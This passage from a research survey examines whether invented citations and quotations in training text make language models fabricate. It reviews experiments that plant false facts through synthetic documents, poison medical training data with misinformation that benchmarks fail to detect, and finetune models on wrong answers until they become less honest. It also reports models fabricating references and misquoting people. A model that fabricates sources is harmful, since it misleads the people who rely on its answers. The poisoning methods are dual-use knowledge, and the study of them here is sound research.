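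All of Claude Opus 5's quotations were exact, compared with 69.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In nearly all the other cases, Opus 5's quotations supported part of the claim. A search of the same guideline sections for better quotations raised its share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Opus 5 had therefore mostly made claims that the guidelines supported, but had quoted too little to prove them.

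Both studies tested quotations from sources the models could consult. There seems to be no comparable study of quotations from memory, which would more directly test what models learn from invented quotations on the web.

A model can also damage quotations that were correct to begin with. Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026. Within a week, *The New York Times* found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, according to the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum puts the number of quotations that did not hold up at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026). One credited the journalist Kara Swisher with something she never said.

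By Rosenbaum's account, the book went through five rounds of editing, during which an AI tool "fixed" some quotations. People caught obvious errors, such as dead links and false DOIs, but missed some of the quotations that read well. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that the *Times* later published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. Cases like these show how a paraphrase can end up in quotation marks, but not how often it happens.

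### Why search changes the question

Models invented few citations when they could choose from a list of real papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a set of records and asked them to cite from it. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's references matched none of the records, and the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.36%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 cited from memory, 22.8% of its references matched no real work, even by Naser's more lenient count.

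Ordinary search is less reliable, partly because the model usually writes out the reference after reading the results. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference to each. Across 2,793 references, 83.6% of the fields were correct, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% came from a different paper or version. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

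The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models still rely heavily on memory when search is available. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because well-known papers also have more web pages that list their details. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although its stated knowledge ends in October 2024, before either year. Search engines had probably indexed fewer of the newest papers. When the researchers had the models revise their references against records from a bibliographic database, 78.3% of the references were correct in every field.

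Tay describes a stricter method, which some academic search tools use. The database gives each passage a code, and the model cites only the code. Ordinary software then checks that the code exists and replaces it with the stored reference, so the model never writes an author's name or a title. This almost rules out fabricated and corrupted citations, but the model can still misrepresent what the source says. Tools that search before answering still often make errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites error rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of the answers in the BBC and EBU audit had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attribution.

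Search can also introduce invented sources. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the phantom article on education data that he was investigating. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. A paid version sometimes recognized the article as fake, after finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Search may also explain why ChatGPT quoted the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war", when he had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". The evaluator thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from news outlets that misquoted him.

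In such cases the model repeats a false attribution it has just read, which it could do even if its training data had contained none. An audit of a search assistant therefore can't show by itself what training on bad source text does. A model with search turned on can also still answer from memory. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the highly cited papers and answered from what it had learned in training. To tell whether an invented source came from a web page or from training, researchers can turn search off, or log the pages the model opens and check whether the source appears on any of them.

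## Does training on unsupported statements make models fabricate more?

Experiments on dialogue, translation, summaries and made-up facts suggest that unsupported training examples cause similar errors in a model's output, at least when they make up a large share of the examples for a task. Invented references make up a much smaller share of a web corpus, and whether they have any such effect is unknown. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the number of fabricated citations or quotations in training data and counts how many the model invents.

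### The missing experiment

A direct test would train several copies of a model on the same corpus, but with the genuine references replaced by invented ones for some of the copies. Researchers would then ask each copy for references, without web search, and count those that do not exist. They would also search the training text for each nonexistent reference that a copy produced, to separate copying from a general tendency to invent references.

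*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study from November 2026, addresses a related question. It compares models with different post-training and questions with different cues to cite, but it does not vary the content of the corpus.

The direct test is expensive, and the small models a university can afford to train already invent nearly every reference. Ministral 3B did so in Topaz and colleagues' test, so worse training text could hardly have raised its rate. One solution would be to make up a small scientific literature and train the model on it, with some papers cited consistently and others invented on the spot. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark with a similar design to test methods for tracing a model's output to its training data. The benchmark's facts are all fictitious, so the model can only have learned them from the training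 documents, and it changes one property of the corpus at a time.

### Unsupported replies in dialogue data

The early evidence comes from models trained to use a document. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets of conversations between crowdworkers, who could draw on a passage of text. Two linguists read 200 replies from each dataset and marked any that contained something the passage did not support. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the linguists did the same for 200 replies from each model.

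| Dataset | Human replies with unsupported content | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 and DoHA, a model with a separate mechanism for reading the passage, both produced more unsupported replies than the people whose replies they were trained on. CTRL is GPT-2 with added signals that steer it toward the passage. It produced fewer unsupported replies than people did on Wizard of Wikipedia, but often by copying chunks of the passage that did not fit the conversation.

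"Unsupported" here includes true facts that a speaker knew, and more than half of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A crowdworker who mentions a favorite film is not fabricating, but a model that copies the remark is, in a sense, because it has never seen a film.

The study also didn't include models trained on clean conversations for comparison, so it can't show how much of GPT-2's 81% came from the training replies. The training replies alone don't determine the rate, since GPT-2 and CTRL had different rates after training on the same data. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the method of choosing each next word and habits picked up in pretraining also contribute.

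### Planted errors in translation

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, did include a clean comparison. They trained five small translation models, each with 42 million parameters. They trained one on only 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences, and each of the other four on the same pairs plus 21,000 wrong ones, about 12% of the total, in which the translation was unrelated to the original. The four sets of wrong pairs differed only in whether the originals, the translations, both or neither repeated.

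The researchers then had each model translate 21 sentences and checked the results by hand. These are the results from German to English:

| Wrong pairs added to the training data | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No unrelated translations |
| Each original and each translation appears once | 7 unrelated translations, none copied from the training data |
| 21 translations, each attached to 1,000 different originals | 9 unrelated translations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
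| 21 originals, each with 1,000 different translations | 16 translations that repeat the same few words |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced exactly |

The third row resembles what happened to the Van der Geer reference, which many papers attached to unrelated claims. The 21 test originals were not in the training data, yet for eight of them the model produced a sentence that the training data had paired with other originals. Scattered invented references are more like the second row, where every wrong pair was different and the model made up new sentences.

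The counts are small, and the effect was weaker from English to German, where the same two kinds of noise produced only two and three unrelated translations. But the clean model produced none in either direction, and the models differed only in the planted pairs, so the pairs probably caused the unrelated translations.

Ordinary test scores hardly revealed the damage. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, the clean model scored 33.65 from German to English and the four noisy ones scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer who looked only at these scores would have thought the models equally good. A developer could also miss that a model invents references if none of the tests require it to give any.

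Raunak and colleagues also used the models to produce training data for other models, which is a common practice. They built an automatic detector for unrelated translations, and it flagged 41 in the original training data. It flagged 120 in the clean model's translations of the same sentences, and 688 in those from the model trained on a few translations attached to many originals. If invented references behave the same way, each generation of models could add more of them to the next one's training text. However, the detector mostly looked for one translation attached to several originals, so it measured repeated errors much better than one-off inventions.

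### Removing the errors again

In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) planted errors in the training data of models that summarize news stories, and also removed errors that occurred there naturally. Planting errors shows that they can cause a problem, and removing natural ones shows how much of an existing problem they account for.

They first swapped place names in the training summaries. For example, they changed "England" to "China" in the summaries of about half the stories where both the article and the summary mentioned England. They did the same with three other pairs of names. Each swap affected between 0.35% and 1.17% of the dataset. The trained model made the same swaps when it summarized new articles.

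These percentages understate the model's exposure to bad examples, because roughly half of the training summaries relevant to an English football team gave the wrong country. The study therefore does not show that bad examples would have much effect if they made up 1% of a corpus and were spread evenly through it.

To trace the swaps back, the researchers took five faulty summaries for each pair of names and corrected them. They gave one copy of the model a little more training on the faulty versions and another copy a little more on the corrected ones. Then they gave every training example *z* a score,

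score(*z*) = loss of the corrected copy on *z* − loss of the faulty copy on *z*,

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. A high score means that the example became harder to predict once the model had learned to avoid the error, which makes the example a likely cause. Finally, they trained a classifier to recognize the kind of example that scored high. The method found the planted examples with an average precision of 93%, compared with 13% for a standard keyword search and 3% for TracIn, an established tracing method.

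The more useful result concerns errors that were already in the data. A model was trained on *New York Times* summaries, and 18.05% of the summaries it wrote named a person who did not appear in the article. When the researchers removed the 50,000 examples that their method ranked as most suspicious and retrained the model, the figure fell to 5.24%, though its summaries matched the human-written ones slightly less well. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by another method, TracIn, left the figure at 17.86%, so the improvement came from the choice of examples and not from the smaller dataset.

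Including a name in a summary when it isn't in the article is fairly close to inventing a speaker in a news story, and the study by Ladhak and colleagues is some of the best evidence that bad training examples cause such errors. But when the researchers removed every training summary in which their software found a name missing from the article, the model still produced such names 7.14% of the time. The software misses some names, so some of the remaining errors may still come from bad examples. The researchers acknowledge that some errors may have other causes, which removing examples might not fix.

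In *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), Filippova labeled each example in a noisy set of Wikipedia biographies by how much of its text the source data did not support. The model could then learn from all the examples, and users could request the most faithful kind of output. Human raters found that the output became more faithful without leaving out more information. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), Kang and Hashimoto dropped the examples that the model found hardest to predict. This raised the BLEU score on a set of restaurant descriptions from 0.64 to 0.72 but barely changed the score for summaries. The method might work badly for references, because it could drop genuine references to obscure papers, which are also hard to predict, and keep phantom references that hundreds of papers repeat.

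### Errors that agree and errors that scatter

Two later studies tested models without a source document, which is closer to recalling a reference from memory. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about fictional entities, so that the models' existing knowledge could not interfere. As the researchers raised the proportion of wrong answers in the training data, accuracy fell and the models gave more wrong answers with high confidence, meaning confidence above their average for correct answers.

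The effect was stronger when the wrong answers to a question agreed with each other, and accuracy fell more slowly when they were scattered. The paper contradicts itself on whether confident errors rose slowly or declined when the answers were scattered. Either way, a model is more likely to become sure of a falsehood if its training data repeats it.

The model made some confident errors even when its training data contained no wrong answers. Xu and colleagues found that each of these questions had on average 27 close neighbors in the training set, which were questions with nearly the same wording whose answer matched the model's mistake. After they removed the closest neighbors and retrained the model, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.2% and confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers. But they chose what to remove by looking at the model's errors, so a developer who removed near-duplicates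 without that knowledge might gain less. Template text could cause the same problem, because a model may fill the slot with the wrong detail.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, to test whether the models would favor the correct solutions. In some corpora the errors were random, while in others one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

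The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and asks which the model considers more probable. This makes models look better than they are. Suppose an error can take 12 forms. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead added up all the wrong answers:

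share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers).

A model with no preference scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the same model scored 48.8%, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters stayed at about 50%, showing no preference for the true rule over the false one. The exception was a rule that made only the first multiplication in a problem wrong, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

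Krestnikov also varied the number of random errors per correct solution, which makes this one of the few experiments with a measured dose:

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected without any preference | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

More errors lowered the probability of the correct solution, but by less than one would expect from their number. Consistent errors had more effect. When they outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 90% of pairs.

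The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed the names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models then favored the true version of a new paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs, about chance.

By analogy, a model should have little ability to discount a nonexistent reference repeated as consistently as the Van der Geer reference. Models will not necessarily discount scattered invented references as they discount random errors in arithmetic. The correct solution to a mathematics problem can be worked out from the problem, but nothing in a paragraph about chemistry determines which article its author will cite, so a model has no equivalent way to favor genuine references.

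### Pretraining on noisy text

At the scale of real pretraining, researchers have mostly studied other kinds of bad text or other effects. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserts random tokens into part of the training mix for Meta's Llama 4 and measures how often training breaks down. Random tokens are more like stray computer codes on a web page than the fluent text of an invented source. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) gives existing models further pretraining on junk posts from Twitter and compares them with models given better posts. The junk reduced their scores on tests of cognitive abilities, but the study did not measure how often the models invented sources.

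Whether a model can learn to fabricate only in certain contexts depends partly on how false statements are distributed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of mentions were of events that certainly did not happen. If these mentions were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be of such events 0.044% of the time (0.0209²). The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. One such mention therefore makes another in the same article more likely, and a model can use this pattern to predict text better. These mentions are only a rough proxy for false statements, since an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

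A model could learn to leave fabricated references out of serious answers if they appeared mainly on certain kinds of page. Some do, such as those on sites that invent experts, but Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references in scientific papers appear among genuine ones, where little on the page marks them as fake. Even a clear warning may not be enough, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models absorbed planted facts from documents labeled false at the top.

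### Searching training data for a model's output

Researchers can also search an existing model's training data for an invented reference instead of training new models. This requires public training data and a quick way to search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

The tool relies on infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the corpus in advance. Infini-gram uses a list with one entry for every position in the corpus, where each entry stands for all the text from that position onward. The entries are in dictionary order, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the middle entry, keeps the half of the list that must contain the phrase, and repeats. In a list of 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42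 steps.

OLMoTrace starts at each token of the model's answer and finds the longest passage from there that also occurs in the corpus. This takes one lookup per token in a sorted index of the corpus. If the whole rest of the answer is not in the index, the longest match is in one of the two entries next to where it would appear. The tool discards passages that lie inside longer ones, then keeps those made of the rarest words, up to one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

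Suppose an OLMo model recommended "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and colleagues. If the title and authors appeared together in hundreds of training documents, the model probably copied the reference. If the model had composed the reference itself, the author's name and the journal would each appear in many documents, but the title would appear in none, or only with other authors.

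OLMoTrace is poorly suited to tracing references because its passages cannot run past a period. It would usually split a reference at the authors' initials and again after the title. A researcher would do better to search infini-gram directly for the title and then check which authors appear beside it.

Exact search also misses near-copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a competing method, because every new name interrupted the match. Exact search could likewise miss a phantom reference that a model had copied with one word of the title changed. A match also does not prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, as Liu and colleagues warn.

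Asking a model the same question several times can also help show whether it copied a fabricated reference from its training data or made it up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named different authors each time for fabricated papers but recalled real papers' authors accurately. A fabricated reference memorized from training data would probably produce consistent answers too, so it would be most useful to combine repeated questioning with a search of the training corpus. A reference that stays the same, appears in the corpus and matches no real work is probably a copy. There seem to be no published results from applying either OLMoTrace or infini-gram to a set of fabricated references.

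The closest results concern software. When models write Python code, they sometimes import packages (collections of ready-made code) that do not exist. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected these invented names from eight models and searched for them in large text corpora. For OLMo, they found 28 of 73 names (38%) in its training data. The developers of the Llama and GPT models had not published their training data, so the researchers searched similar public corpora and found between 42% and 72% of the names.

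Several of the invented names are placeholders, such as "your_module", "yourapp" and "your_project_directory". Tutorial readers are meant to replace these with a name of their own, but the models used them as if they were real packages. This is the most direct evidence that placeholder text can pass from training data into a model's output as a false claim that something exists. Other names referred to real things in their original context, such as a file in one project, but the models repeated them where those things didn't exist.

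These figures may overstate the share of copied names, because some of the names are ordinary words, such as "container", that would appear in any large corpus. Exact search also failed to find 45 of OLMo's 73 names, so copying whole names probably explains fewer than half of them.

Other kinds of error had less basis in the training data. When models described meetings between historical figures who could not have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was usually in the corpus. Ravichander and colleagues also asked models for references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of these claims, and a third of the titles were invented. But the researchers did not search the corpora for those titles, so it is unclear whether invented references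 have as much basis in the training data as the package names or as little as the imaginary meetings.

More elaborate methods try to estimate cause directly. Influence functions use a model's internal calculations to predict how an output would change if the developers had trained without a given document. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not check whether the documents with the highest influence scores had the property being studied. A document might score high for an invented chemistry reference because it is about chemistry or has a reference list, even if it contains no fabrication. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that results conflict on whether such methods beat a simple keyword search.

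### From source documents to memory

In the dialogue, translation and summarization studies, the model was given a source text, and its error was to depart from that text. Bad examples taught it that an answer need not follow from the source. A model that cites from memory has no source text, and its error is to supply a reference when it does not know one. None of the three studies tested that error, so their results don't show how often a model would invent a reference, or whether it would invent more of them than its training data contains.

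The training data also contained far larger shares of wrong or unsupported text than real corpora do. Wrong pairs made up 12% of the translation data, more than 60% of the dialogue replies had unsupported content, and half of Krestnikov's solutions were wrong. Zhao and colleagues' highest estimate for any collection of papers was about 2% of references. At lower rates, the effect might shrink in proportion or disappear below some level.

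Copying, though, may depend less on a text's share of all the training data than on its share in a particular context. Ladhak and colleagues' model learned to write "China" from about 1% of its data because that 1% was concentrated in stories about England. Similarly, nearly all the papers that cite Van der Geer present the article as real. Larger models may also copy such text more readily. GPT-3 reproduced "vegetative electron microscopy", but GPT-2 did not.

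The link between repetition and copying is the finding most likely to apply to references. It appeared in translation, and the studies of made-up facts and mathematics also found that errors misled models more easily when they were consistent with each other. The link also fits Topaz and colleagues' test, in which models rarely reproduced phantom references that appeared only once.

It is much less certain that scattered fabrications teach a model to invent new ones. They did in the translation experiment, but there the two sentences in a wrong pair visibly differed in meaning. An invented reference in a list looks just like a genuine reference to a paper the model has never seen anywhere else. Either one teaches the model to put a plausible author, title and journal in that position. A corpus with only genuine references might therefore teach nearly the same habit. Removing the invented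 ones could stop a model from repeating the Van der Geer article without making it invent fewer references of its own.

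## Can such text change a model's beliefs or its honesty elsewhere?

A model can come to treat a false claim as true after training on a few thousand documents that assume it. It can also become less honest about unrelated subjects after training on answers that contradict what it has already learned. Researchers produced both effects with large amounts of data about one claim or one kind of mistake. Invented references and quotations on the web are much more scattered, and usually nothing in the training data shows that they are false.

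Changes in a model's beliefs and changes in its honesty need different tests. A model that has learned from the web that Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake" will probably give that answer however the question is worded. If training had made the model more willing to make unsupported claims, it would also name a speaker for a quotation that a researcher had just made up.

### Popular misconceptions

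*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly. It introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because the answer is common in its training text. Some of the questions are about famous lines that people misquote or credit to the wrong person. A line credited to the wrong person is a fabricated attribution, though in these cases an old and often repeated one. The largest models of the time generally did worst, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

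The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues compared existing models without changing their training data, so they could not show which text caused a particular mistake.

### Planting a false fact

To show that training text causes a false belief, researchers have to add the text themselves. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, using documents written by a language model. They started with a description of an imaginary world in which some false claim was true, for example that cakes are baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The language model listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, then wrote and revised thousands of them. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were extra pretraining data.

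Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if its behavior is consistent with that claim in a wide range of contexts. They tested this with two kinds of multiple-choice question and an open question. In a fourth, stricter test, they showed the model descriptions of the real world and the imaginary one and asked it to reason about which was more likely.

The trained models accepted a wide range of false claims, but not the most absurd ones. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem. But when it saw both laws described, it identified the inverse-square law as the real one. A single question can therefore give a misleading picture of what a model believes.

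The researchers also gave the trained models a range of reasoning, knowledge and safety tests, which for Haiku included TruthfulQA. Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B changed little. GPT-4o-mini got much worse, which they attribute to the way they had to train it. Haiku and Llama learned a falsehood from tens of thousands of documents without becoming much less reliable in general.

Smaller models' beliefs may be less stable. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters also changed its beliefs on control questions, where they should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters mostly kept its beliefs on those questions.

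### How deep the belief goes

*Believe It or Not* used the same method to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, mixing the invented documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. To find how many invented documents were needed, it trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more obvious falsehoods required more.

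The researchers then tried to talk the models out of these beliefs by telling each one that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and by having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact over four turns. The models kept most of the plausible beliefs, and some defended them with details from the imaginary world. When the false fact was in the prompt instead of the training data, the model often gave it up.

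They also examined a smaller model with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish most of the planted falsehoods from true facts, but not the most plausible ones. Even a successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may be detecting a quirk of the invented documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise. A convincing answer does not prove belief either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may be playing a role, or may answer differently in another context.

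Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions about the false fact as models trained on varied documents, but they applied it much less in related tasks. Template text, such as the plumbing company's four hundred town pages, is more like the paraphrases, so it might teach a model to repeat a claim without affecting much else.

*Believe It or Not* includes an experiment on invented sources. The researchers had Claude rewrite the training documents so that the people and institutions in them were well-known real ones, believable fictional ones, or absent. The trained models believed the false fact to about the same degree in all three cases. This suggests that deleting fake experts from a corpus would not weaken a model's belief in their claims if the claims stayed in.

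Placeholders also mattered little. The first drafts of the documents contained some, such as "[Name Here]", but making the documents more realistic strengthened belief much less than making them consistent and explicit about the false fact. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts, which removed placeholders and other errors, greatly strengthened belief. They later found a bug that had made the drafts inconsistent, and once they fixed it, revision helped only modestly.

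All these tests measured belief in the claim, not in the source. One sample training conversation recommends 450°F for cakes and lists a real textbook, *Professional Baking* by Wayne Gisslen, among its references. The tests did not measure whether a model trained on such conversations would credit Gisslen with the advice or invent more references.

### Misinformation as a small share of a corpus

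In *Believe It or Not*, half of the documents in that stage of training were invented. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a far smaller share in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In one case, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%.

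The affected models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so ordinary tests missed the damage, as they had in Raunak and colleagues' translation experiment.

The 0.001% share in Alber and colleagues' experiment was one million tokens, about the smallest amount that planted a belief in the *Believe It or Not* experiments, and in both studies the text concentrated on one subject. The invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for 2025 would make up a share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix only about an eighth as large. They also cover every field of science, and many of them may support true claims. Alber and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a false claim repeated on many pages than to thousands of references that each appear once.

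### Does a source make a false claim more convincing?

People often trust a claim more when it comes with a reference, and a model trained on their writing might do the same. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested this in prompts. They combined 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations, and also tested each claim without one. Another model, given the correct labels, judged whether each answer was a hallucination, and two researchers checked a sample of 1,500 answers.

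The table shows how error rates changed, in percentage points, when the prompt included a fabricated citation.

| Model | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Up 22.3 | Down 13.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Up 19.6 | Down |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up 15.0 | Down 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Up 10.2 | Up |
| Phi-4 Mini | Up 3.8 | Up |
| Gemma 3 4B | Up 3.7 | Up |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Up 3.2 | No clear change |

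Fabricated citations increased errors on false claims in only three of the seven models, and by less than five points. They reduced these errors in the Llama, GPT and Claude models. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation may make these models examine the claim more closely. But the Llama, GPT and Claude models also had the largest increases in errors on true claims, so the citations may simply have made them more likely to reject any cited claim, true or false.

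Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so fake sources were not the only problem. However, the real citations for general-knowledge claims came from papers in other fields, so doubting them could have been reasonable. The journal's prestige made almost no difference, but the citation's wording made more. Putting the source first, as in "According to...", was usually among the riskiest formats, while giving only an author and year was usually the safest.

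Two of the models Khurana and colleagues tested made more errors on false claims without a citation than on true claims with a fabricated one. Gemma 3 4B misjudged 42.2% of the false claims and 24.1% of the true ones, while DeepSeek misjudged 19.4% and 16.3%. These results contradict the paper's statement that every model made the most errors on true claims with fabricated citations.

These results come from prompting, so they do not show what a model learns from training on text with citations. A prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model can still draw on what it learned in training and reject the claim. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make the words of each document more probable, whether or not they are true. This may be why sources made no difference to belief in *Believe It or Not*, although the two studies used different models and tests. Some earlier evidence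 suggests that models can learn which sources to trust.

Beliefs that come from a prompt are weaker, too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen them by training a model to accept any facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still gave way to push-back more easily than models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

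### From wrong answers to dishonesty

A model could also learn a general habit from bad text instead of a particular claim. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such habits in a model's internal activity. The researchers recorded the activity when a model showed a trait, such as hallucination, and when it did not, and calculated

*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

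They call *v* a persona vector. If fine-tuning moves a model's activity in the direction of *v*, the model should show more of the trait. The researchers fine-tuned models on flawed data, including mathematics problems with wrong solutions, and measured how far the models' activity shifted toward hallucination and other bad traits. The size of the shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models then showed.

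In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one narrow area, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it goes beyond the subject of the training data and is not just a loss of ability. It also notes that the reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup.

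In at least one case, fine-tuning also reduced a model's honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

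Unlike risky financial advice, most invented references are not harmful in themselves. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. One of the milder trivia answers puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

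The more wrong the training answers were, the worse the model behaved on unrelated questions. With mathematics training data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the most extreme. After training, the model gave wrong answers to new questions on the training subjects, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned more probability to the correct answers. The researchers also found shifts toward dishonesty and overconfidence in the model's internal activity.

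They suspect that the damage comes from training a model to assert what it does not believe. To test this, they chose 12 recent facts that the model already knew and generated two sets of training answers that stated a false version of each. For the first set, they told the model writing the answers to state the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a description of a world in which the false version was true. They then fine-tuned models on the questions and answers, leaving out the instructions and the description.

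After training, they used a probe to measure how far each model still favored the truth:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements.

All the models trained on the first set stated the false fact, but those that still believed the truth more strongly gave more misaligned answers (a correlation of 0.96). For 11 of the 12 facts, models trained on the answers from the imaginary world were less misaligned, and most of them believed the false version. This suggests that a model stays more honest if it comes to believe a falsehood than if it only learns to state it.

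The explanation is plausible but not yet established. The two sets of answers also differed in wording, and the first set caused more misalignment even when comparing models with the same surviving belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only Qwen and Gemma models and one lightweight fine-tuning method, and they did not test training on documents.

They also tried to use persona vectors to predict which data would do more damage. Both sets of false answers scored higher than true ones on hallucination and dishonesty, but about the same as each other. The vectors could detect that the data was false but could not predict how much it would change the model's behavior.

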